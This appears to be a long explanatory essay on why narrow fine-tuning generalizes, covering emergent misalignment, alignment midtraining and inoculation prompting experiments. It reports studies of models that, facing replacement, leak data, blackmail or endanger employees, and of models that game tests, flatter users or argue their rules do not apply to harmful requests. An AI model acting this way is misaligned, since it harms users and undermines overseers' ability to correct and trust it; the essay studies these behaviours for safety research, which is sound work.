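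Hsu and Griffiths then taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb appeared 18 times with one word order and never with another. People who thought they were hearing a speaker of the language overwhelmingly judged the missing combination ungrammatical. Others saw the same sentences but had to guess whether each was grammatical, with feedback, and most of them accepted the missing combination. Fine-tuning on responses resembles the guessing task, so the absence of questions about cars from the training data should not be evidence for or against the model giving bad advice about cars.

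Developers can also include the prompt tokens in the loss, as *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) does. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompts and responses separate weights between 0 and 1, though they measured benchmark performance and not how far a trait spreads. Including the prompts would not be enough to produce the size principle, because a network could learn that the next question will probably be medical and separately learn to answer any question badly. The principle applies only if the network also learns that the behaviour is limited to the range of the questions. One test would be to train on the same data with prompt weights of zero and one. If extra examples narrow the behaviour only when the prompts count, the size principle is a good explanation. If they narrow it in both cases, the cause must lie outside the loss.

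A network's predictions can depend on the topic even when the likelihoods are equal. For example, another network could have two weights and output the badness of the advice from 0 to 1. One input is 1 for every question, and the other is 1 for medical questions and 0 for the rest. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the medical data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), which predicts a badness of 0.5 for a question about cars, and more medical examples don't change this. But if the network represents the topic three times as strongly, so that the medical input is 3, the final weights are (0.1, 0.3) and the badness for cars is only 0.1. In this small example, how much the bad advice spreads to other topics depends on how strongly the network already represents the medical topic.

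### Adding good answers on other topics

Suppose the developer adds three sound answers about cars to the 300 bad medical ones. The hypothesis "err on all medical questions" gives each sound answer a probability of 0.95. The table gives illustrative probabilities for one sound answer under several hypotheses, and shows how much the three answers together lower each hypothesis's odds relative to "err on all medical questions".

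| Hypothesis | Probability of a sound answer about cars | Fall in odds after three |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat these answers | 0.95 | None |
| Err on the topics in the set | 0.95 | None |
| Give bad advice on anything | 0.1 | 857-fold |
| Be a malicious speaker who sometimes helps, to gain trust | 0.3 | 32-fold |
| Be a malicious speaker only when medicine comes up | 0.95 | None |
| Give bad advice on everything except cars | 0.95 | None |

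A few good answers to non-medical questions should therefore count heavily against the hypothesis that the model gives bad advice on every topic, which thousands more bad medical answers can't do. They don't count against a malicious character that appears only in medical contexts. Similarly, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that good examples removed broad misbehaviour on ordinary questions but not on prompts resembling the bad data. The variety of the good answers also matters. Three good answers about cars are consistent with bad advice on everything except cars, while one each about cars, cooking and tax would count against that hypothesis.

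How much a counterexample shows also depends on why the learner thinks it is there. Under weak sampling, it can only rule hypotheses out. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, work out what changes under strong sampling, when someone has deliberately picked a case at random from outside the rule. If there are n possible cases and the rule covers |h| of them, the probability of picking that one is

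1 / (n − |h|)

This favours the largest rule that excludes the counterexample. If questions fall into 20 equally common topics and only medicine gets bad answers, a random counterexample has a 1/19 chance of being about cars. If every topic except cars gets bad answers, the counterexample must be about cars. Each sound answer about cars therefore favours "everything except cars" over the medical rule by 19 to one. But each bad medical answer favours the medical rule by the same factor, so 300 of them would easily outweigh three sound answers about cars.

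A counterexample can even make people more willing to extend a property to new cases. Voorspoels and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people were told that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain. They were more convinced that Bach's does too if they also heard that Metallica's doesn't. In Voorspoels and colleagues' own experiments, such effects appeared when people believed that a helpful person had chosen the facts, and disappeared when they believed the facts were a random sample. If a fine-tuned model treated its data as a teacher's selection, adding correct answers about cars to a set of wrong medical answers could make it err more often on medical topics missing from the set, though the usual loss gives no reason to expect this.

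An account based on similarity makes a different prediction about which questions benefit. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard model of how people sort things into categories. In this model, the strength of each category is the sum of the new item's similarities to all the known examples in that category. The probability of choosing a category is its share of the total strength of all the categories.

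Suppose a question about brakes has a similarity of 0.01 to each of the 300 bad medical examples, which gives bad advice a strength of 3. If the model's earlier training gives sound advice a strength of 10, the probability of bad advice is 3/13, or 23%. Adding 30 sound answers about cars, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the brake question, raises the strength of sound advice to 25 and lowers the probability of bad advice to 11%. A cooking question with a similarity of 0.01 to every medical and car example stays at about 23%. But if the model had learned the rule "give bad advice on anything", the car answers would be evidence against that rule and should improve its cooking answers too. Testing a third topic could therefore distinguish similarity from rule-following, unless the model had switched to the rule "give bad advice on everything except cars".

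### Tight about style, loose about topic

The loss does score responses, so a version of the size principle applies to them. A hypothesis that allows many kinds of response divides its probability among them. Suppose one hypothesis allows bad advice in 50 equally common styles, and another allows it in only one of those styles, the short, confident paragraph. If every training answer is a short, confident paragraph, each answer favours the narrower hypothesis by 50 to one, and four answers together favour it by more than six million to one.

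A model should therefore closely learn the style and format of its training responses. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) reports that the range of a model's outputs narrows after fine-tuning, though it attributes this to the neglect of rare patterns in the data and the forgetting of earlier knowledge. The model may also use the learned style on prompts unlike those in its training data. If the training prompts are all medical questions, "answer medical questions in short, confident paragraphs" and "answer everything in short, confident paragraphs" give the same probability to every training response, so the data can't determine which other prompts the style should apply to.

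The same reasoning can distinguish between kinds of speaker. If an openly malicious speaker would mock or threaten the user half the time, a bland wrong answer is half as probable from that speaker as from one who always gives bland wrong advice. Twenty bland answers therefore multiply the odds against the openly malicious speaker by about a million. A fine-tuning set with many kinds of harm would leave that speaker more plausible.

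### Five accounts and their predictions

The table compares five accounts. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of entrenchment is a prior learned from earlier training. The size principle row is based on the assumption that the model treats the training questions as evidence of where the behaviour applies. The speaker account comes from Marks and colleagues, who ask of a training prompt x and response y, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the pair makes the assistant more like that character. In literal learning, the model learns the behaviour only for prompts that share the topic and format of its training prompts.

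| Account | More examples on one topic | Varied topics | Changed format at test | Stated reasons in the data | Prior training | Distant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment or learned prior | Same spread | Wider, because narrow rules drop out | Little effect, unless earlier training tied behaviour to format | Favour the rule that usually goes with such reasons | Decides between tied rules | Full effect wherever the favoured rule applies |
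| Size principle | Narrower | Much wider | Weaker, if all the examples shared one format | Matter if they reveal how someone chose the examples | Sets starting odds that the examples soon outweigh | Sharp drop outside the smallest plausible rule |
| Similarity | Wider | Wider, mostly near the new topics | Weaker as the format moves away from the examples | Matter only by changing what the examples resemble | Changes which prompts count as similar | Gradual decline |
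| Inference about the speaker | Wider at first, then level | Wider | Little effect, unless the format suggests another speaker | Can remove the spread | Changes which speakers are plausible | Full effect wherever the character would show |
| Literal learning | No spread | Adds only the new topics | Behaviour disappears | Become another cue that the behaviour needs | Little effect | None |

The accounts disagree most clearly about the effect of adding examples. In the similarity calculation above, using 3,000 bad medical answers instead of 300 would raise the probability of bad advice about brakes from 23% to 75%, whereas the size principle predicts a fall. Hendrickson and colleagues found both effects in people. More examples of a category led people to widen it when they were learning two categories, but to narrow it when they had seen examples of only one. It isn't obvious which task fine-tuning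 resembles, because the new data may all be bad advice while the model's earlier training contained plenty of good advice.

Training on more examples usually means more updates to the weights, which could strengthen the behaviour on every topic. If bad answers rise from 40% to 90% on medical questions and from 4% to 9% on questions about cars, the proportion that carries over is still one tenth. A fair comparison would keep the number of updates fixed, or use models that give bad answers equally often on medical questions.

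Varied topics are less useful for choosing between accounts. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) explain why in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, using the example of a hormone. If dogs and wolves have the hormone, it could belong to canines, placental mammals or all mammals. Weak sampling leaves the three equally probable, while strong sampling favours canines by thousands to one. If the examples are dogs and koalas, only "all mammals" fits, whatever the sampling. Variety therefore widens the conclusion under both kinds of sampling, but by much more under strong sampling.

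Hayes and colleagues tested this with 184 people. Some read that the examples had been picked to illustrate the range of living things with a property, and others read that a student had found them by opening a book at random pages. Varied examples were more convincing in both groups, but the difference was smaller in the second group. That group also generalized more broadly overall, with an average rating of 5.23 out of 7 compared with 4.33. If fine-tuning resembles weak sampling, models should generalize broadly from narrow data fairly often, and adding topics should broaden generalization less than it otherwise would.

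A variation is to spread a fixed amount of bad data over more topics. Nadaf uses this to contrast two accounts. In one, the data are evidence about the speaker, so bad advice in four fields should suggest a generally bad adviser more strongly than the same amount in one field. In the other, which he calls accumulation, training on a narrow task happens to change parts of the network that also control unrelated behaviour, so dividing the data could weaken the broader effect.

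Stated reasons change the predictions of the speaker account more than those of the other accounts. Suppose every user in the training set asks for a wrong answer to use in an exam for nurses. The responses are the same as before, but they no longer suggest malice, so the speaker account predicts little misbehaviour elsewhere. Literal learning predicts the same result on ordinary prompts because they don't contain the exam request. We could distinguish the two accounts by adding that request to a prompt about cars. Under the speaker account, the model should follow the instruction and give a wrong answer, while under literal learning it should not if it has tied the behaviour to medicine as well as to the request.

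The prior-training account can compare starting weights to a Bayesian prior only up to a point. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) criticizes the idea that meta-learning gives a network such a prior. A Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that enters the objective and keeps influencing learning, whereas good starting weights are a single point where the search begins. The usual fine-tuning loss also has no term for the prior. Long training could therefore move a model away from its earlier habits even when the examples don't favour either rule, so the "same spread" prediction is more likely to hold for short runs.

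The optimizer may also affect which generalization a model draws, although none of the five accounts mentions it. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues on networks trained from random weights, the optimizer mattered most when there were few examples. Narrow fine-tuning sets are often small too, so two runs on the same 300 answers with different optimizer settings could generalize differently without contradicting any of the accounts.

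### Results that several accounts would explain

If a model trained on bad medical advice also gives bad advice about cars, that counts against purely literal learning but does little to distinguish between the other accounts. A learned prior could favour the general rule, the training data could suggest a careless speaker, or the two kinds of question could have similar activations (the internal numerical states the network computes while processing text). Even the size principle allows some generalization beyond medicine after a few examples. If training on more varied topics makes the bad advice spread further, that is similarly weak evidence, because every account except literal learning predicts it.

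The learned-prior and speaker accounts overlap most, because what a model has learned about which traits go together in people is itself a prior. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning works much like Bayes' rule, with each training response raising the weight of the speakers who would probably have given it. They consider this view somewhat too strong for the evidence. The speaker account can be tested separately only when it predicts a trait that the examples never show, as it does for the question about ruling the world.

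The speaker and similarity accounts can also be too flexible. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the speaker account doesn't predict how coherent the resulting persona will be, or whether it will explain all of the model's behaviour. Someone could therefore attribute bad advice about cars to a malicious speaker, and good advice about cooking to that speaker's inconsistency. Likewise, a researcher who learns that advice about cars got worse can usually find some way in which cars resemble medicine. To make either account refutable, researchers have to measure similarity, or collect judgments about the likely speaker, before they see how the fine-tuned model behaves.

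## Can the same fine-tuning data teach two models different values?

If a learned prior determines which rule a model adopts when several fit the examples equally well, two models with different earlier training should generalize differently from the same data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what a model trained on just before fine-tuning. Its method adds a stage after pre-training, called midtraining, in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its "model spec", a developer's description of how the model should behave. The documents look like ordinary reports, reviews and articles, and the model learns to predict their text as it did in pre-training.

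### One set of cheeses, two explanations

The fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which the assistant stated preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value cheap and easily available things, because they value American things, or because they just like those cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to a pro-America outlook. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

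The documents name the model whose preferences they describe. In the *Model Spec Midtraining* data set on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one pro-America document is a survey of the food preferences of Llama, "the AI assistant developed by Meta". Another is a review of a Californian Monterey Jack cheese, with Llama as the reviewer.

The team tested the models on topics other than cheese. They measured the affordability value by asking about unfamiliar items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the pro-America value by asking for opinions on economic and cultural questions. On average over four training seeds, each model favoured the value from its own documents. Control models trained on the documents and general instruction-following, but not the cheese data, showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese data.

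### What did the cheese data add?

Because the documents state the values outright, they may have taught those values directly, with the cheese data adding little. Or they may have changed what the cheese data taught, and only in that case did the same fine-tuning data teach different values. For a model trained on documents saying that Llama likes cream cheese because it is American, each cheese answer could reinforce a pro-America outlook.

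The documents-only control counts against the simplest version of the first explanation, because the values were stronger with the cheese data than without. But we also need to know what the cheese data do to a model that has read no documents. Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 62% with documents only and 52% with cheese data only. If the two effects simply add up, a model with both should reach 64%. If it reaches 75%, the remaining 11 points come from the combination. For a trait T, this interaction is

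T(both) − T(documents only) − T(cheese only) + T(neither)

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated the interaction for each. The table gives the interactions in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
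| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

Seven of the twelve intervals lie entirely above zero, and chance alone would produce fewer than one. So the documents probably do change what the cheese data teach, at least in some models. But the effect is inconsistent. Llama shows the largest pro-America interaction and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo shows the opposite. The intervals also come from a single training run per condition, so they don't include the variation between seeds. Baines and colleagues always used a model's most probable answer, which hides any shift too small to change that answer.

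A positive interaction doesn't prove that the cheese data pushed a model towards the value. The cheese data lowered pro-America answers even in the OLMo model that had read the pro-America documents. Its interaction is positive only because the drop was larger, at over nine points, in the copy that had read no documents.

A third possible explanation, which resembles the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, is that the cheese data teach the base model only that it is the Llama from the documents, so everything else it has read about Llama now applies to it. We could test this by giving Llama an unrelated trait in the documents, such as a love of chess. If the cheese data mainly teach the model that it is Llama, they should strengthen the love of chess too, whereas if they are evidence for the value that explains the cheeses, only that value should get stronger.

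### Ships, a charter and the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues' main experiment uses an invented world, so the models have fewer relevant associations from pre-training. An AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which sets requirements such as skill and then gives priority to crews with fewer voyages that year, regardless of price. Or it can maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, both motivations led to the same crew. The team then tested the models on cases where the two motivations led to different crews. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

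| Documents in midtraining | Before the examples: charter's crew / cheapest crew | After the examples: charter's crew / cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| About charter-following dispatchers | 33% / 14% | 90% / 7% |
| Unrelated text | 16% / 7% | 37% / 55% |
| About profit-maximizing dispatchers | 19% / 30% | 5% / 92% |

Before the examples, the models in the first two rows both preferred the charter's crew by a little over two to one. After identical examples, the first preferred it by about thirteen to one and the second preferred the cheapest crew. This is stronger evidence than the cheese experiment that the documents a model is trained on first affect the result of later training. It doesn't show exactly how, because the models were bad at the task before the examples, and more than half of the answers from the model with unrelated text were unreadable. The charter documents may already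 have taught the model a motivation that it could act on only after it learned the task.

The documents were much less effective when they only described the behaviour, without the specific worked cases that about half of them usually contained. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the usual set raised the rate of charter choices from 22% to 65%. When the team replaced the worked cases with the same amount of general description, the rate rose only to 37%.

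A few conflicting examples also removed much of the effect. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The GLM model that had read the charter documents then chose the charter's crew 13% of the time instead of 90%. In the opposite test, with 164 pro-charter examples, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time instead of 92%.

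Baines and colleagues call the motivations brittle because the models had trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining text, but Bayes' rule predicts something similar. The other 8,028 examples fit both motivations equally well, so they don't offset the 164 that conflict. If each conflicting example is nineteen times as probable under the profit motive as under the charter, together they shift the odds by a factor of 19^164, or more than 10^209. Few priors could outweigh that. It is more surprising that the documents still had an effect. After the 164 pro-charter examples, the model midtrained on unrelated text chose the charter's crew 77% of the time, while the model midtrained on profit documents did so 38% of the time.

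Developers still face a practical problem because real fine-tuning data contain mistakes, and a small share of examples that contradict the intended value may determine what the model learns.

### From cheese to sabotage

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a safety problem. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations with one question and one answer, in which the assistant followed the spec. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

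| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor spec-based fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The percentages are average rates of misaligned actions. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Baines and colleagues confirmed the main finding for Qwen2.5. In their training runs, the rate was 6% with documents and fine-tuning, and 44% with fine-tuning alone. But when they replaced 2% of the answers with ones that violated the spec, the rate rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When they replaced 20%, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of about 67%.

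The documents made the most difference when fine-tuning data were scarce. Li and colleagues varied the amount from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and found that models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times less data for a similar result. With the largest sets of answers that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. We would expect this if the documents act as a prior, because enough data can outweigh a bad prior. But both versions were already near zero, so the test could not show any remaining difference.

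### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also gave the reasons for each rule, and the third instead divided each rule into many subrules, which made it about as long as the second. The team used the same amount of training text for all three specs, so any advantage of one over the others must come from the content of that text.

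Both the reasons and the subrules reduced misaligned actions compared with the rules alone. The reasons were more effective against policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The result supports explaining rules, but the subrules also helped, so part of the benefit may come from making the rules more specific.

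Reasons can also appear in the fine-tuning answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a chance to misbehave and did not. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour in similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The usual fine-tuning loss can account for this difference. An assistant that has learned to avoid this kind of trap is about as likely to refrain from blackmail as one that cares about ethics, but it is less likely to explain why blackmail is wrong.

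Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for a model's rules made little difference in a different setting. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including a preference for the American cheeses used by Li and colleagues and a pro-America rule. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from the pro-America one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and all three learned to do so at similar rates. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon".

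These results do not directly contradict Li and colleagues. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for breaking their rules, and American interests are an unusual reason not to help a criminal. They also ran the training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference between the constitutions.

In a side result that bears more directly on the cheese experiment, later reinforcement learning often weakened the pro-America preference but mostly left the cheese preference intact. No constitution consistently preserved its preferences better than the others. If the cheese preference had depended on the pro-America value, it should have weakened too. The model with the third constitution cited American interests when asked about its choices, so it had learned the explanation. But the team had also trained the cheese preference directly, so the model's choices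 may never have depended on that explanation.

### When later training has nothing to do with the documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects. OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well in difficult situations, the second on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither set. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which had found that training on such documents affected later behaviour. All three versions then received reasoning post-training on maths, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

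On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents behaved about equally well on all but two tests. On one of those two, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better. On agentic tests, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's experiment tested whether the direct effect of the documents would last through long training on other tasks. It had no equivalent of the cheese data. A correct solution to a maths problem is no more likely to come from a well-meaning assistant than from a malicious one, so the documents could not change what the model learned about character from such examples. The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' work is the documents-only control, which also showed a weaker effect. The two results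 are compatible, but OpenAI's is evidence against the idea that training on documents alone gives a model lasting values.

Other experiments mostly follow the same pattern. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the effects of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, though the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also calls for.

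In June 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind described a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. They trained it on documents that attributed good traits to Gemini, and then on chats that showed those traits. The chats improved behaviour on all four of their safety tests. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the improvement from the chats. But they helped only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's abilities.

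| Experiment | Training after the documents | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Cheese preferences that fit the described value | Stronger than with documents alone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewards for harmless behaviour | Persisted |
| Google DeepMind | Chats that showed the described traits | Better behaviour on most tests |
| OpenAI | Maths, coding and reasoning | Mostly gone except on similar questions |
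| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Unrelated instructions | Advantage gone after 5,000 examples |

The effects lasted when the later training fitted the content of the documents. But the experiments also differ in their models, documents and tests, so this is only a plausible reading of the table. A team could check it by training copies of one model on the same documents and then giving each copy a different kind of post-training.

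Baines and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, and their result suggests that the training method matters as well as the content. They trained a Gemma model on the ambiguous dispatcher task in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34%. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8%, although following the charter and seeking the lowest price still earned the same reward. Perhaps the lowest price is easier to work out than the charter's choice, so the models learned to earn the reward that way first.

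Models can also describe a value without acting on it. The early Gemini models could list the traits from the documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. The GLM model that switched to choosing the cheapest crew after 164 conflicting examples could still describe the charter, and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed the charter. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to find out which lesson it learned.

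### How much does a learner's history decide?

The dispatcher experiment supports the general idea behind Goodman's theory of entrenchment, that a learner's history matters, because the models differed only in their midtraining documents. The effect also grew with the amount of midtraining, as entrenchment would suggest. After fine-tuning on the same ambiguous examples, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma chose the charter's crew 18% of the time with 1 million tokens of midtraining, 39% with 5 million, 49% with 19 million and 65% with 50 million. The rate for models midtrained on unrelated text stayed between 18% and 29%.

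A learner's history only shifts the odds between the rules that fit its later data, and it matters most when those data support the rules equally well. The documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters at any amount Baines and colleagues tried. In larger models, a few conflicting examples or a different training method could change the result even when the documents were the same.

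These experiments are also an imperfect test of Goodman's explanation. Besides giving the model practice in using "American" or "affordable" to make predictions, the documents also said that Llama had those values and explained how its tastes followed from them. That is closer to teaching an overhypothesis about which traits go together. A more direct test would use documents in which affordability often predicts what shoppers, cities and companies choose, without mentioning Llama or cheese. If the cheese data then made the model favour affordable clothes and cars, its past use of the predicate would explain this much better than anything it had read about itself.

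## Does the model infer what kind of speaker wrote the data?

The midtraining documents described a model's character directly. According to the speaker account, a model can also pick up a character from training answers that never describe one, because an answer is evidence about the kind of speaker who would give it. Researchers have used this idea mainly to explain emergent misalignment, which they first found in models trained on flawed code.

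### Flawed code, with and without a reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without warning the user. Dubiński and colleagues write that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Its misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The 6% rate is probably a fairer measure of how far the behaviour spread, because Betley's team had fixed the wider set in advance.

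The team also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. Neither set produced broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, and models trained on the second set again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

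The flawed code was the same in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. Changing the request can change what the model learns because the loss depends on the probability of each response given its request. The educational control is the main behavioural evidence that models generalize from the apparent intent behind an answer.

### Who would write this?

Marks and colleagues call their version of this idea the persona selection model. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described as a kind of character. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces its words, much as we distinguish a character in a novel from the author.

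On this account, someone who puts security flaws into code without being asked is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. The same reasoning applies to harmless traits. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might. They also predict that teaching an assistant to say "I don't know" when it is keeping something confidential would make it more willing to lie elsewhere, while teaching it to say "I can't say" would not.

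They argue that training would work this way because changing which kind of person a pre-trained network imitates is an easier way to fit new data than building a new behaviour from scratch. This resembles the argument about simplicity bias. They compare the process to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes instead of growing new limbs.

A small calculation shows how the inference could go. Suppose a learner starts with a 2% probability that the speaker is malicious. A malicious speaker inserts an unrequested flaw with probability 0.5, and any other speaker does so by mistake with probability 0.01. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is

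0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 50.5%

If the user asked for the flaw, almost anyone might supply it. If the probability of supplying it is 0.95 for a malicious speaker and 0.9 for anyone else, the same calculation gives a 2.1% chance that the speaker is malicious, so the estimate barely changes.

Taken literally, this calculation proves too much. A second unexplained flaw would raise the probability of malice to 98%, and 6,000 of them would make it a near certainty, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most questions. One reason may be that a malicious speaker doesn't show malice in every answer. Another is that the learner has more than two hypotheses. Suppose 2% of speakers are malicious and 10% are careless, and both kinds insert a flaw half the time. Flawed code then rules out competent speakers but can't separate the other two, so the probability of malice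 never rises above 2/12, or about 17%. (In the actual data, though, every program had a flaw, which suits a saboteur better than a careless programmer.)

Marks and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning strictly follows Bayes' rule, so their account predicts the direction of a change in behaviour but not its size. Researchers can test it by changing what an answer implies about the speaker while keeping the answer the same.

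### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

Two teams published such a method in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. They added an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then tested the fine-tuned model without that instruction. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

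Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model used both on other topics. When they trained on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't adopt it as a general habit.

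They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three data sets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment for all three. In the code experiments, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording that didn't mention errors did not.

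The instruction has to match the pattern of good and bad examples in the data. In another experiment, the model was fine-tuned on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones whose prompts did not. Telling the model that it was evil did little to prevent the trigger from producing misaligned answers later. Telling it that it was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token worked well, even though the instruction didn't identify the token. This fits the speaker account, because a speaker who is always evil would not have written the secure programs.

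The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour. The table shows the correlation between how well an instruction elicited the behaviour before training and how well it prevented the behaviour afterwards.

| Unwanted behaviour in the training answers | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |
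| Agreeing with a user's wrong solution to a maths problem | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Abusive replies to online posts | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

Instructions unrelated to the behaviour, such as "Answer in English", did much worse. But the method was sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". If we think of the instruction as a reason for the speaker's behaviour, it isn't obvious why those two sentences should have such different effects.

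### Explanation or weaker training?

Tan and colleagues also describe a mechanism that doesn't mention speakers. If an instruction already makes an answer likely, training has less left to change. For a simple choice between a flawed and a sound answer, where the model gives the flawed one with probability p, the loss is −log p, and the push that each example gives to the flawed answer's score is proportional to

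1 − p

An instruction that raises p from 0.01 to 0.9 cuts the initial push from 0.99 to 0.1. The model would then learn less of everything, including whatever leads to broad misalignment.

The two explanations overlap, because an instruction that gives a good reason for an answer also makes the answer less surprising. Nadaf separated them to some extent by measuring the first weight update in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. An inoculating instruction made this update push less towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, while a scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The difference remained after correcting for the size of the update, so the instruction changed the update's direction and not just its size. Nadaf did not train the model to the end with the instruction, and later updates may behave differently.

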